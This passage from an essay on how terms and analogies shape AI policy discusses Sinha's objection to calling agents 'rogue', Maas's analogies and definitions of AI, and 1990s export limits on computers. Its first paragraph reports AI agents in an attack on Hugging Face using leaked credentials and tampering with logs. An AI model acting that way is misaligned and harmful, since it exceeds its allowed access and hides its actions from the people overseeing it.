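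Sinha also objects to words such as "rogue" in reports of the attack on Hugging Face. Plain language is clearly better here, since "rogue agents" makes the software sound responsible, whereas "software that OpenAI was running" points to the company. But the incident is worrying even if the agents don't have minds, because in Sinha's own account they used leaked credentials and tampered with logs.

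Technical descriptions also favour some policies over others. Maas notes that "pattern-matcher", one of his 55 analogies, draws attention to bias and to the limits of what AI can do. Someone who thinks of a model only as a text predictor may not ask whether it could break into a server. Maas also cites a study which found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by comparison with human performance. The study suggested that the policymakers' definition might draw their attention to future threats. By the same reasoning, the technical definition could draw attention away from them.

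Even a definition based on a number can mislead. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined by speed. Maas says the rule treated the technology as far too static. By 1999 an ordinary Apple desktop computer was fast enough to fall under the restrictions, and Apple ran an advertisement boasting that the government had classified the computer as a weapon.
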